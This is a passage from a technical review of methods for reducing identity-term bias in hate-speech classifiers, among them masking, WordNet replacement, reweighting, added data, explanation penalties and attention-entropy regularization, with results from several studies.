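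The templates also favor methods that hide the identity term, because the term never affects the correct label. "I hate all" followed by a group is toxic for every group on the list, so a classifier loses no accuracy if it can't tell the groups apart. If the researchers edited the test sentences too, most terms would produce identical sentences and the differences would nearly disappear automatically. The templates don't test cases where the term does affect the label. Garg, Perot and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which people often use as an insult, unlike "That's so straight".

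*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposes separate measures that could reveal such a problem. One is the version of AUC that Ghosh and colleagues used, which falls when the classifier wrongly flags harmless posts containing a term. Another compares abusive posts containing the term with harmless posts without it, and falls when the classifier misses abuse. Masking the term could improve the first score and worsen the second, which a single pinned AUC might not show.

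### WordNet's replacements

WordNet's broader terms are often no broader than the words they replace. At level 0, the program replaced "straight" with "homosexual" and "queer" with a homophobic slur. If developers make the same replacement in new posts, the classifier will score a harmless post containing "queer" as if it contained the slur. If they edit only the training posts, posts in which people describe themselves as queer will contain the slur but still be labeled harmless, and the classifier may learn not to flag it.

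Starting higher up avoids these mistakes but removes more meaning. "Muslim" becomes "person", then "cause", then "entity", because WordNet classifies a person as a kind of cause. A single setting for all words can also give similar groups different replacements, because those groups can be at different heights in the database. Badjatiya and colleagues note that "Hindu" needs three steps to reach the level of generality that "Muslim" reaches in two.

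### Bias can move to the replacement word

Replacing a skewed word with an ordinary one adds the skewed word's posts to those containing the ordinary word. In the invented dataset used earlier, "muslim" is in 120 posts, 72 of them abusive. Suppose "person" is in 1,000 other posts, 80 of them abusive. After the replacement, "person" is in 1,120 posts, 152 of them abusive, and its skew ratio has risen from 0.8 to about 1.4. The strong skew of "muslim" is gone, but a very common word is now slightly skewed towards abuse.

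Tanmay Garg and colleagues looked for this effect in their survey of bias in toxic speech detection. They used Waseem and Hovy's tweets and BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, with WordNet replacements starting at level 3. "Muslim", "woman", "terrorist" and "driver" all became "being", "feminist" and "liar" became "someone", and "hate" and "freedom" became "state". They then measured Pinned Bias on both the original words and the replacements:

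| Words tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| original words | 0.027 | 0 |
| replacements | 0.002 | 0.016 |

Tanmay Garg and colleagues conclude that the bias shifted from the original words to their replacements. They point out that Badjatiya and colleagues tested only the original words, so those results couldn't have shown the shift.

The shift is real but small. With only three replacement words, an average of 0.016 could come from one word scoring 0.55 and two scoring below 0.5, if the scores are from the asymmetric variant. The experiment, a proof of concept according to the survey, covers one dataset and one replacement method. Still, people write "being" and "someone" far more often than "terrorist", so even a slight bias could affect many posts.

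The replacements also destroyed useful evidence. "I hate that woman" would become "I state that being", which no classifier could recognize as hostile.

The survey suggests correcting the shift by adding ordinary tweets that contain the replacement word. Few new tweets with "being" would be abusive, whereas new tweets with "muslim" might often be. However, most of the added tweets would use "being" as a verb, as in "being late", so the classifier would learn little from them about how people discuss Muslims.

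### Deletion and masking across four platforms

A reserved mask can't pass its skew on to an ordinary word, because nobody uses the mask in a real post. Ramponi and Tonelli therefore edited only the posts they used to develop the classifier and left the test posts unchanged.

The researchers expected masking to work better than deletion. If developers delete "muslim" from hateful posts, the posts keep their labels, and the classifier may learn to associate hate with harmless words nearby. If they mask the word, the classifier can associate hate with the mask instead, which does no harm because the mask never appears in the test posts.

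To test this, they trained the language model BERT separately on posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront and tested each version on all four platforms. They edited either the 40 identity terms or the 82 other tokens that their annotators judged to be spurious signs of hate. The table shows averages calculated from their results for the twelve cases in which the training and test posts came from different platforms. The false positive rate covers only harmless posts that contain one of the identity terms.

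| Edit to the training posts | False positive rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23.6% | 64.0 |
| identity terms deleted | 17.2% | 62.6 |
| identity terms masked | 11.8% | 62.0 |
| other tokens deleted | 25.6% | 63.9 |
| other tokens masked | 23.2% | 63.9 |

Masking identity terms halved the average false positive rate and lowered it in all twelve cases. Deletion lowered it less and raised it in two cases, both with classifiers trained on Stormfront. But masking lowered F1 in eleven of the twelve cases.

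Masking reduced false positives most when the classifier was trained on Twitter posts and tested on Stormfront posts. The false positive rate fell from 40.2% to 11.6%, while F1 fell from 67.7 to 63.1. The published rates are consistent with a test set containing 161 harmless posts with an identity term, in which case the number wrongly flagged would have fallen from about 65 to about 19. The drop in F1 is less certain because the masked version's score had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across only three runs.

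Masking the other tokens raised F1 in five of the twelve cases and deleting them raised it in seven, mostly by less than a point. When Ramponi and Tonelli deleted them from the Twitter posts, the false positive rate on Stormfront rose from 40.2% to 54.2%. Without words like "people" and "trump", the classifier may have relied even more on identity terms.

Ramponi and Tonelli's cross-platform list probably left out words like "football", so masking such words could still be useful. Their false positive rate also excludes harmless posts without an identity term, where masking the other tokens might have helped.

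Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, found a similar trade-off when they deleted identity terms from both training and test posts. They measured false alarms on New York Times articles that contained the terms, assuming none of the articles were hateful.

| Training posts | Terms deleted | News articles flagged | Recall | F1, hateful class |
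|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | none | 22.2% | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| Gab | 25 | 10.2% | 60.1 | 63.4 |
| Stormfront | none | 7.7% | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Stormfront | 10 | 7.5% | 57.0 | 54.6 |

On Gab, deletion halved the false alarms but also lowered recall. Recall varied a lot between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Deletion made almost no difference to the Stormfront classifier, which had flagged few news articles to begin with.

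### Abuse that names its target

If a classifier raises fewer false alarms and its F1 still falls, it is probably missing more hate. The recall Kennedy and colleagues report on Gab supports this explanation. Some loss is unavoidable, because the target is part of what makes a post hate speech. In *HateCheck*, a collection of test sentences, "Artists are parasites to our society" doesn't count as hate speech, but the same sentence about Muslims would. Deleting "artists" and "Muslims" would make the two sentences identical, so no classifier could label both correctly.

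Masking protected groups preserves this difference if developers also mask them in new posts, since "artists" would remain visible, but it hides which group a post is about. To see how much this matters, Sahaj Garg, Vincent Perot and colleagues examined the errors of a related method, which trains a classifier to give similar scores whichever identity term a comment contains. The new classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught and corrected only 20 of the original's errors. One of the researchers judged that naming a different group could change the correct label for 27 of the 83 missed comments.

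The loss may also fall unevenly on different groups. In the same study, the share of harmless comments that the classifier passed differed between identity terms by an average of 8.4 percentage points before masking and 3.9 points after, so false alarms were spread more evenly across groups. But protection from abuse became less even, as the difference in the share of toxic comments that the classifier caught rose from 8.2 to 11.4 points.

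Some of the drop in F1 after masking may come from losing a shortcut. On a white supremacist forum like Stormfront, many posts that mention Jews or Black people are hateful, so a classifier can catch a lot of hate by flagging these words wherever they appear. Masking prevents this, and Ramponi and Tonelli regard the lower score as a more realistic measure of what a fairer classifier can do. Overall F1 can't distinguish the loss of this shortcut from the loss of a real ability to recognize attacks on a group, so developers would have to check which hateful posts the classifier misses only after masking.

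A low false positive rate alone is easy to achieve. *HateCheck* tested SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool, and found that it flagged none of the neutral or positive sentences that named a protected group. But it caught only 8% of the sentences expressing open hatred of a group, such as "I hate" followed by the group's name, and none of the sentences calling a group disgusting or vile.

Newer classifiers may have more trouble with missed hate than with false alarms. In September 2026, Wang and Song (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026) tested four large language models on 421 *HateCheck* templates, each filled in with the names of seven groups. Differences in false alarms between the groups largely disappeared when the sentences were otherwise identical, but Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against other groups, and DeepSeek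 Flash missed it 4.4 points more often.

The models had to explain their decisions. In 30 templates, Hy4 Preview missed hate against women but correctly classified the same sentence about another group. In 22 of them, it dismissed the sentence about women as personal or not aimed at a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence named another group. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex didn't close the gap.

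Masking identity terms to prevent false alarms would do little for these models. Replacing each group's name with a phrase such as "a protected group" might help them catch the hate they miss, because they would receive the same sentence for women as for every other group. Wang and Song did not test this. The replacement would also require a program that can tell whether "black" refers to people or a color.

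## What happens when the words stay and the data or the training is changed?

Deleting or masking "muslim" hides which group a post is about, so the classifier loses some of the information it needs to recognize an attack on Muslims. Other methods keep the word. Some add posts or give some posts more weight to change how often the word occurs with each label, while others change the training so that the classifier relies less on the word. Most of these methods still start from a list of bias-prone words, and if "idiot" is on it, they will teach the classifier to ignore an insult.

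### Adding neutral posts

The Wikipedia data has too few harmless comments containing "gay", so Dixon and colleagues added some. They did the same for the other identity terms with the most uneven distributions, adding enough harmless text to lower each term's toxic share to that of the whole dataset, 9.6%. By the earlier estimate, 370 of the 640 training comments with "gay" were toxic, so reaching 9.6% would take about 3,200 more harmless comments, for a total of about 3,850. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 texts for all terms, so "gay" probably accounted for most of them.

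The new texts came from Wikipedia articles, which Dixon and colleagues assumed to be harmless. To check, they had 1,000 of the texts labeled, and 99.5% were harmless. Finding harmless comments with these terms would have cost much more, since the rarity of such comments had caused the problem.

Dixon and colleagues balanced each length bracket separately. Otherwise the classifier could have learned that "gay" is harmless only in long texts.

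More training data might help by itself, so they also trained a control on the original comments plus 4,620 randomly chosen article texts. The table shows averages over ten classifiers of each kind. The first two columns show the sum, on the template sentences, of the differences between each term's false positive or false negative rate and the overall rate, so 0 would mean the same rate for every term.

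| Training data | False positive differences | False negative differences | AUC, real comments | AUC, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original comments | 7.4 | 3.7 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| plus random texts | 7.8 | 3.7 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| plus texts with the terms | 5.3 | 3.1 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

With about 50 terms, the average gap in false positive rates fell from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11. Accuracy barely fell, but most of the bias remained. The random texts slightly widened the gap, so the improvement came from the terms and not from the extra data.

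One possible reason for the modest effect is that articles are more formal than comments. A classifier could learn that "gay" is harmless in formal prose and still treat it as a sign of abuse in casual writing. The articles also contain other words, so one about gay marriage, for example, makes "marriage" look a little more harmless too. Tanmay Garg and colleagues point out in their survey that a template test with a fixed list of terms may miss biases that enter the data this way.

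### Posts written by language models

A language model could write harmless posts about gay people or Muslims in the style of comments and at any length, which would avoid the mismatch that comes from using encyclopedia text. But the posts would have their own patterns of wording, and some research on generated abuse shows that such patterns can be strong.

In *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had versions of Llama 3 and Qwen write toxic counterparts of neutral texts, then used the results to train programs that rewrite toxic text politely. These programs scored up to 30% lower than ones trained on text written by people, because the language models kept using the same few insults. Such repetition would also be a problem in training data for a classifier, because a handful of insults would become extremely skewed and the classifier would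 learn little about the others.

*ToxiGAN* (2026) uses a language model to guide a smaller text generator. It reports that the resulting toxic posts can be as useful as real labeled ones when data is scarce. It measures usefulness by F1, which is a poor measure of false alarms on particular words. Generated abuse that names a group would also skew that group's name further toward abuse, unless someone added enough harmless posts naming the group to balance it.

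*PersonaHate* (November 2026) tries to get more variety by having language models write as different personas. It attributes the limited diversity of earlier generated data to direct prompts and fixed templates. Its tests cover four outside benchmarks and 34 identity groups, and it concludes that the generated posts are effective training data. Anyone who adds such posts to a dataset should still recount the words afterwards.

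### Giving some posts more weight

It is also possible to balance a dataset without any new text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, give each post a weight, and the training algorithm multiplies the classifier's error on that post by the weight:

w = Q(y) ÷ P(y | z)

Here y is a post's label and z stands for the listed terms in the post. P(y | z) is the share of posts with those terms that have label y, and Q(y) is the share that should have it. Zhang and colleagues set Q(y) to the label's share in the whole dataset.

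They counted 868 comments with "gay" in the full Wikipedia dataset, 57.4% of them toxic, close to the earlier estimate from rounded percentages. If "gay" were the only listed term, a toxic comment containing it would get a weight of 0.17 (0.096 ÷ 0.574) and a harmless one 2.12 (0.904 ÷ 0.426).

| Comments with "gay" | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| toxic | 498 | 0.17 | 83 |
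| not toxic | 370 | 2.12 | 785 |
| all | 868 | | 868 |

After weighting, 9.6% of the comments with "gay" count as toxic, the same share as in the rest of the data. Comments without any listed term keep a weight of about 1. In the actual experiment, z also included the comment's length. Many combinations of terms and length were too rare for estimating P(y | z) from counts, so Zhang and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

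Under certain assumptions, weighting the training posts provably recovers a fair dataset, one in which identity terms don't help predict the label. The most doubtful assumption is that a post's chance of getting into the dataset depends only on its label and its identity terms. Collecting posts by searching for an anti-Muslim slur breaks this assumption, because the search finds one kind of abuse against Muslims and misses others, which weighting can't restore.

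A dataset that is fair in this sense also differs from reality, where abusers target some groups more than others. That is defensible for identity terms but a mistake for insults, because the weighting would erase an insult's value as evidence of abuse. In the invented dataset, abusive posts with "idiot" would get a weight of 0.13 and harmless ones 3.6.

Zhang and colleagues compared weighting with added text on two datasets. For the Civil Comments data, the added text consisted of 15,249 Wikipedia comments.

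| Dataset | Method | False positive differences | False negative differences | AUC, real comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | none | 7.4 | 3.7 | 0.960 |
| Wikipedia | added text | 5.3 | 3.1 | 0.959 |
| Wikipedia | weights | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.956 |
| Civil Comments | none | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.928 |
| Civil Comments | added text | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.928 |
| Civil Comments | weights | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.922 |

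The first two Wikipedia rows are Dixon and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues report them at a tenth of their original values, which supports the earlier guess that the originals were sums over ten classifiers.

Weighting did slightly better than adding text on both datasets but lowered accuracy slightly more. A classifier that never flags anything has a false positive difference of zero, but the classifier with near-zero differences on Civil Comments still caught most toxic sentences. Its overall false positive rate on the templates fell from 3.5% to 0.1%, and the share of toxic sentences it missed also fell, from 6.8% to 6.1%.

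A third experiment illustrates that danger better. It used 12,097 tweets labeled sexist or normal and compared weighting with gender swapping, which adds copies of tweets with words like "he" and "she" exchanged. Swapping reduced the false positive differences from 0.147 to 0.047, and weighting reduced them to 0.057. But the AUC on the templates was only 0.65 with swapping and 0.69 with weighting, and random guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers treated men and women similarly, but they were bad at recognizing sexism in these sentences.

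Weights become extreme when a word appears in almost no harmless posts. Suppose a word occurs in 100 posts, 98 of them abusive, in a dataset where 35% of posts are abusive. Each of the two harmless posts then gets a weight of 32.5. Together they count as 65 posts, but they are only two examples, and a large model could memorize them.

### Does a balanced dataset make an unbiased classifier?

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested this on a much larger scale, though not on abuse. They used SNLI and MNLI, whose labels mark whether one sentence follows from another, QNLI, a related dataset of questions and sentences, and QQP, a set of question pairs that may be duplicates. No single word should reveal the answer in these tasks. They searched for weights on the training examples that would make each label equally common for every word that occurred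 at least 100 times (between 3,770 and 6,854 words per dataset). They preferred weights to machine-written text because such text might introduce new patterns.

The weights reduced the average skew in three datasets but increased it in MNLI, which already had little. Serrano and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the three datasets where skew fell, with and without the weights.

One test for model bias uses the 50 words most strongly linked to each label. It compares the model's accuracy on test examples where such a word appears with its usual label and on those where it appears with another label. A model that had not learned the link between word and label should be equally accurate on both groups. A permutation test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model's correct answers were spread at random over the two groups.

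Without weights, this probability was below 1 in 10¹⁶ for every model trained on SNLI or QQP, and with weights it rose but was still at most about 1 in 80,000. The QNLI models showed only weak signs of bias without weights and no significant signs with them. RoBERTa might have brought some bias from its pretraining, so Serrano and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch. All of those were biased, with or without weights.

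These probabilities measure how certain it is that some bias remains, not how much remains. In a large test set, even a small gap in accuracy can be highly statistically significant, so the bias may have shrunk considerably. Examples with an unusual label could also be of lower quality, which may explain some of the gap.

Serrano and colleagues suggest two reasons why the bias survived. One is that weighting the examples doesn't add variety to the rarer ones. The other is that balancing single words made two-word phrases more skewed. The table shows how far, on average, a label's share among examples with a word or phrase is from its expected share. The phrases are a random sample of 200 per dataset.

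| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Phrases, before | Phrases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The same thing can happen with abuse. In the invented dataset, 72 of the 120 posts with "muslim" were abusive, so each of those gets a weight of 0.17 and each of the other 48 gets 2.25. Suppose 20 of the posts contain "muslim neighbors" and two of these are abusive. That is 10%, the same as the base rate, so the phrase is not skewed. After weighting, its abusive share falls to 0.8%, and the phrase becomes a sign that a post is harmless. If "muslim invasion" occurs only in abusive posts, its abusive share stays at 100%.

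This is weaker evidence against balancing than it may seem. Zhang and colleagues balanced about 50 identity terms, which disturbs the rest of the data much less than balancing thousands of words, and they saw large improvements on whole sentences. But balanced word counts are not enough to show that a classifier is unbiased, so someone still has to test the classifier itself.

### Too little balance and too much

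In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that more thorough balancing can't solve the problem. Suppose "very good" and "not bad" are positive in the training data, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears equally often in positive and negative examples, but a model can memorize the pairs. It will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

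Balancing the pairs would require positive examples of "not good" and negative examples of "very good", which would leave nothing to learn from these texts. In general, if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced, no text can be used to predict its label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the spurious links and keep enough useful information.

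Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone should look for that point, because readers rely on likely meanings when the context is unclear. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model that has learned this will guess right more often. By the same reasoning, a classifier should learn that "idiot" is usually an insult. They make an exception for social biases, which there is good reason to keep a model from learning, although they expect balancing to work only partly there too. This supports balancing "muslim" and leaving "idiot" alone, but someone would again have to sort the list first.

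Among other remedies, they suggest letting a model decline to answer when it is unsure. They tested a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews on a sentence in which the film, to the writer's great surprise, had turned out different than expected. It is unclear from the sentence whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of the words "great" and "surprise".

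That example also shows why letting a model decline to classify posts may not help much with bias-prone words, since a model this confident would never decline. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) raises this problem for toxicity classifiers. Sending uncertain posts to a person works only if the classifier's confidence is equally reliable for all groups. If training has made the classifier confidently wrong about harmless posts that mention gay people, it won't send those posts to a moderator.

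### Penalizing reliance on listed words

Serrano and colleagues conclude that solutions may have to focus on the model instead of the data. Kennedy and colleagues had already tried this by penalizing the classifier during training whenever a listed word had a large effect on its score.

To build their list, they trained a logistic regression on single words from the Gab posts and picked 25 of the highest-weighted words that name a group, including "muslim", "women" and "homosexual". The published list also contains "democat", apparently a misspelling that people on Gab used. For Stormfront, they kept the ten terms that were also among the top words of a classifier trained on that forum. Because they chose only group names, the penalty did not apply to ordinary insults or most slurs.

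The penalty needs a measure of how much a word matters. Kennedy and colleagues used Sampling and Occlusion, or SOC, a method for explaining a model's predictions. For the word "muslim" in a post, it works as follows:

1. A language model replaces the words around "muslim" with other plausible words.
2. The classifier scores the new text, once with "muslim" and once with a blank in its place.
3. The method repeats this with other replacements and averages the differences.

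In symbols, the importance of a word w is

φ(w) = the average of s(x) − s(x without w) over the sampled contexts

where s(x) is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate", before it converts them to probabilities. The training then minimizes

L = L′ + α × the sum of φ(w)² over all listed words w in the post

L′ is the ordinary classification error, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If "muslim" raises the raw score by 2 on average and α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4. Because the effect is squared, the penalty is the same if the word lowers the score by 2, which also discourages the classifier from using "muslim" as a sign of harmlessness.

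This method differs from deletion because it averages over contexts. It penalizes the general effect of "muslim", but the classifier can still use the word in combination with the words around it. Kennedy and colleagues also tried a simpler score that blanks out the word in the original post without changing the words around it.

The test for false alarms was the same as for deletion, with 12,500 New York Times articles for Gab and 5,000 for Stormfront.

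| Training | Gab: articles flagged | Gab: F1 | Stormfront: articles flagged | Stormfront: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 22.2% | 67.9 | 7.7% | 55.4 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 16.8% | 69.5 | 6.1% | 55.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 9.9% | 66.7 | 4.6% | 55.0 |
| simpler penalty, α = 0.1 | 10.6% | 64.1 | 4.6% | 53.8 |

On Gab, the strong SOC penalty reduced false alarms about as much as deleting the words had, but recall was 69%, compared with 60% after deletion. On Stormfront, where deletion had made almost no difference, the penalty lowered false alarms by about 40%. Using the penalty roughly quadrupled training time.

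The penalty also changed which words mattered most. In the Gab classifier, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking by importance and "islam" fell 882. Some of the words that took their places are plausible signs of hate, such as "traitor" and "poisoned". But "stayed", which has no obvious connection to hate, rose 5,606 places into the top 20. The penalty may have replaced one bias with another, as in the WordNet experiment, where the bias moved to the replacement words.

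The original top 20 also included "nihon", "nitrous" and "niro". Like the rare surname in the earlier example, they may share a word piece with a slur, here the n-word. No identity list would contain them, yet all three became less important after the penalty.

A repetition of the experiment was less encouraging. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reused the original code and got these results for the share of news articles flagged:

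| Training posts | SOC penalty | Original study | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | α = 0.1 | 22.2% to 16.8% | 29.5% to 25.4% |
| Stormfront | α = 1 | 7.7% to 4.6% | 8.1% to 9.1% |

Purohit and colleagues count the Stormfront improvement as reproduced, although their figures show slightly more false alarms. Standard deviations between training runs were two to six points, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. They didn't repeat the strong penalty on Gab, which had worked best. In their runs, deletion reduced false alarms on Gab to 15.7%, much further than the weak penalty did, but it again lowered F1.

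The evidence for the method is therefore promising but limited. Five years after Kennedy and colleagues' study, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) still noted that relatively little research had examined whether explanations of this kind can make hate speech detection fairer.

### Filtering the data and training against a biased model

Zhou and colleagues tested whether general methods that other fields had developed to stop models from relying on shortcuts also work for detecting abusive language. They trained RoBERTa to classify 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic, from the mostly random sample that Founta and colleagues collected.

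Their first method trains RoBERTa together with a deliberately biased model that sees only how often listed words occur in a tweet. During training, the two models' predictions are combined:

combined prediction = softmax(log p + g × log b)

In this formula, p stands for RoBERTa's probabilities, b for the biased model's, and g for a number set for each tweet during training. Softmax rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose g is 1 and the biased model gives a tweet full of swear words a 95% probability of being toxic. The combined prediction is then 95% even if RoBERTa's own probability is only 50%. Learning the swear words would improve the combined prediction little, so training pushes RoBERTa more towards other signs of abuse. After training, the researchers discard the biased model.

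The second method, which needs no list, removes tweets that look too easy and trains a model on the remaining third. AFLite drops tweets that simple classifiers usually get right. DataMaps tracks a model during training and sorts tweets by how confident the model is in the correct label. Confidence stays high for easy tweets, stays low for hard ones and varies for ambiguous ones. Zhou and colleagues trained models on each of these groups and, for comparison, on a random third of the tweets.

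The table gives false positive rates for tweets in each of their three word categories, and F1 for toxic tweets overall.

| Training | Inoffensive group names | Slurs and similar words | Swear words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 10.2% | 85.7% | 64.7% | 92.3 |
| against a model of swear words | 14.0% | 85.7% | 43.7% | 85.6 |
| against a model of all listed words | 11.2% | 71.4% | 44.6% | 86.9 |
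| random third | 9.3% | 83.3% | 67.2% | 92.2 |
| AFLite | 11.3% | 85.7% | 68.0% | 91.9 |
| ambiguous tweets | 7.4% | 85.7% | 64.4% | 92.5 |
| hard tweets | 6.3% | 85.7% | 62.0% | 92.6 |
| easy tweets | 5.9% | 83.3% | 60.3% | 91.9 |

As described earlier, training against a biased model reduced false alarms for swear words but increased them for group names. Neither version was aimed mainly at group names. Those words occurred in only about 4% of the tweets, too few for Zhou and colleagues to build a useful biased model from them alone.

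Training on hard tweets worked best overall because it reduced false alarms for group names without lowering F1, but the counts are small. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 293 harmless tweets in the group-name category, of which the ordinary classifier flagged 30 and the one trained on hard tweets flagged about 18. The only clear improvement in the middle column is probably a difference of two tweets.

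In the easy third of the data, swear words and group names were both more strongly correlated with the toxic label than in the full dataset (0.77 instead of 0.67 for swear words). Yet the classifier trained on that third flagged fewer harmless tweets containing swear words or group names. It was also worse at telling toxic from harmless tweets that named a group, so it may have flagged fewer of these tweets whether or not they were toxic. Either way, Zhou and colleagues found, as Serrano and colleagues later did, that changing the skew in a dataset doesn't reliably change the classifier in the same direction.

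They also tested the classifiers on 3,000 sentences, where the toxic ones, such as a remark that French people smell, contain hardly any swear words. Training against a biased model helped somewhat and filtering didn't, but every classifier did poorly. Reducing a classifier's reliance on swear words evidently doesn't teach it to recognize abuse without them.

### Correcting the labels instead

Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting wrong labels works better than training a model on them and then trying to remove its bias. Their evidence concerns dialect. They had GPT-3 rewrite tweets in African-American English as white-aligned English, using four example translations. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier rated its translation harmless, they changed the label. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed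 with 84% on average.

| Training | False positives, African-American English | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 16.8% | 92.3 |
| against a model of dialect | 16.1% | 92.3 |
| hard tweets | 13.7% | 92.6 |
| corrected labels | 12.7% | 91.6 |

Some of the drop in F1 may not be a real loss, since the test tweets still have their original labels. On separate tweets by users who had stated their race, the ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of those by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users. With corrected labels, the rates were 10.6% and 6.9%. Training on hard tweets had barely changed the ordinary classifier's gap.

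Zhou and colleagues warn against using this procedure in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African-American English. The procedure also can't be applied to a list of bias-prone words. A translation between dialects is supposed to keep the meaning, so both versions should have the same label. Replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" changes the meaning, so the new sentence's label doesn't show whether the original label was right.

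## Can word bias be found and reduced without counting words in the training data?

Counting words requires the labelled posts, and most people who use a classifier have never seen them. A site that uses a large language model to detect toxic comments can't count how often "muslim" occurred in abusive text during the model's training. Word lists also go out of date as people coin new slurs and argue about new topics.

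Lists of single words miss combinations, too. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, give the example of a politics forum where posts with "the wall is" or "the wall should" usually complain about the US border wall, and many are hateful, though no single word in either phrase is suspicious. To find such phrases, they used a program to infer a grammar from the posts in nine hate-speech datasets and measured how strongly each grammatical pattern went with the hateful label, so their method still involves counting, but of patterns instead of words.

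They then gave each pattern a second score:

relative spuriousness = D(local) − D(global)

D measures how much the probability of "hateful" falls when the pattern is missing from a hateful post. D(local) comes from a classifier trained on one dataset, and D(global) is the average across classifiers trained on each of the nine datasets. An insult should matter to all the classifiers, so its score should be low. "Trump is" matters mainly to a classifier whose training data linked it to hate, so its score should be high. But a bias that all nine datasets share would also get a low score, and many identity words are linked to hate in nearly all of them. Zhang, Chen and Yang found those words separately, using PMI.

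### Spreading a classifier's attention

In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) propose a way to train classifiers without a list of bias-prone words. Their method, EAR, works on models such as BERT, which process text in layers. Each layer computes a new representation of every token as a weighted mix of information from all the tokens in the post. The weights, called attention, add up to 1. If nearly all the weight for "girl" is on "girl" itself, its representation hardly depends on the rest of the post, and the classifier may react to the word alone.

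Entropy measures how evenly a token spreads its attention:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. In a post of ten tokens, the entropy is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 2.30 if every token gets a tenth. Training then minimizes

L = L′ − α × the sum of the average entropy in each layer

As in the explanation penalty, L′ is the ordinary error and α sets the strength of the added term, but here that term applies to every word. Spreading attention more evenly lowers L, so training pushes the model toward it.

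The entropy term is weaker than it looks because Attanasio and colleagues average each layer's sets of attention weights and apply softmax to the averages before calculating the entropy. The averages all lie between 0 and 1, so softmax makes them nearly equal. With ten tokens, the entropy can then range only from about 2.23 to 2.30, so α must be large for the term to have much effect.

The table compares EAR with ordinary training and with SOC, the explanation penalty that Kennedy and colleagues applied to listed identity terms. Its AUC is the version Ghosh and colleagues used, which falls when the classifier gives overly high scores to harmless sentences that contain an identity term.

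| Tweets | Training | AUC, templates | F1, hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, misogyny | ordinary | 0.67 | 70.2 |
| English, misogyny | SOC | 0.77 | 60.5 |
| English, misogyny | SOC without "woman" and "women" | 0.67 | 43.7 |
| English, misogyny | EAR | 0.75 | 70.8 |
| Italian, misogyny | ordinary | 0.48 | 83.6 |
| Italian, misogyny | SOC with a translated list | 0.46 | 81.7 |
| Italian, misogyny | EAR | 0.49 | 84.7 |
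| English, several kinds of hate | ordinary | 0.67 | 70.1 |
| English, several kinds of hate | SOC | 0.56 | 86.2 |
| English, several kinds of hate | EAR | 0.71 | 91.9 |

The results for English misogyny are the most convincing. EAR reduced bias almost as much as SOC, without lowering F1. SOC lost nearly all of its benefit when two of the 24 terms were removed from its list. This is a severe test because all the templates are about women, but it is easy to leave a group out of a list by mistake.

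The other results are weaker. In Italian, every classifier did slightly worse on the templates than random guessing, so EAR's small lead means little. In the third dataset, 88% of the tweets are hateful, and a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 94, higher than EAR's. On the templates, half of which are harmless, the published scores imply that EAR's F1 for the harmless class was 13, compared with 61 for ordinary training, so EAR must have flagged nearly all the harmless sentences. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the sentences.

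Because EAR doesn't use a word list, it also discourages the classifier from focusing too much on insults. That can help with slang and song lyrics. Attanasio and colleagues give examples of tweets that only EAR classified correctly, including a friendly use of "hoe". But some of their other examples are abusive tweets aimed at men, which count as harmless only when the task is to detect misogyny.

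Attention entropy can also produce a list of suspect words. After ordinary training, Attanasio and colleagues ran the training tweets through the classifier again and looked for the words with the lowest average entropy. For English misogyny, the top ten were "girls", "stupid", "shut", "trying" and six vulgar or misogynistic words. For the third dataset, most were slurs, but the list also included "okay".

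Counts would probably have found many of these words, but not all. The n-word was in the third dataset's top ten, and 92% of its uses were hateful. But 88% of all posts in that dataset were hateful, so the word's skew ratio is only about 1.05. Attention entropy therefore gives different information from counts, but this way of using it still requires the training posts.

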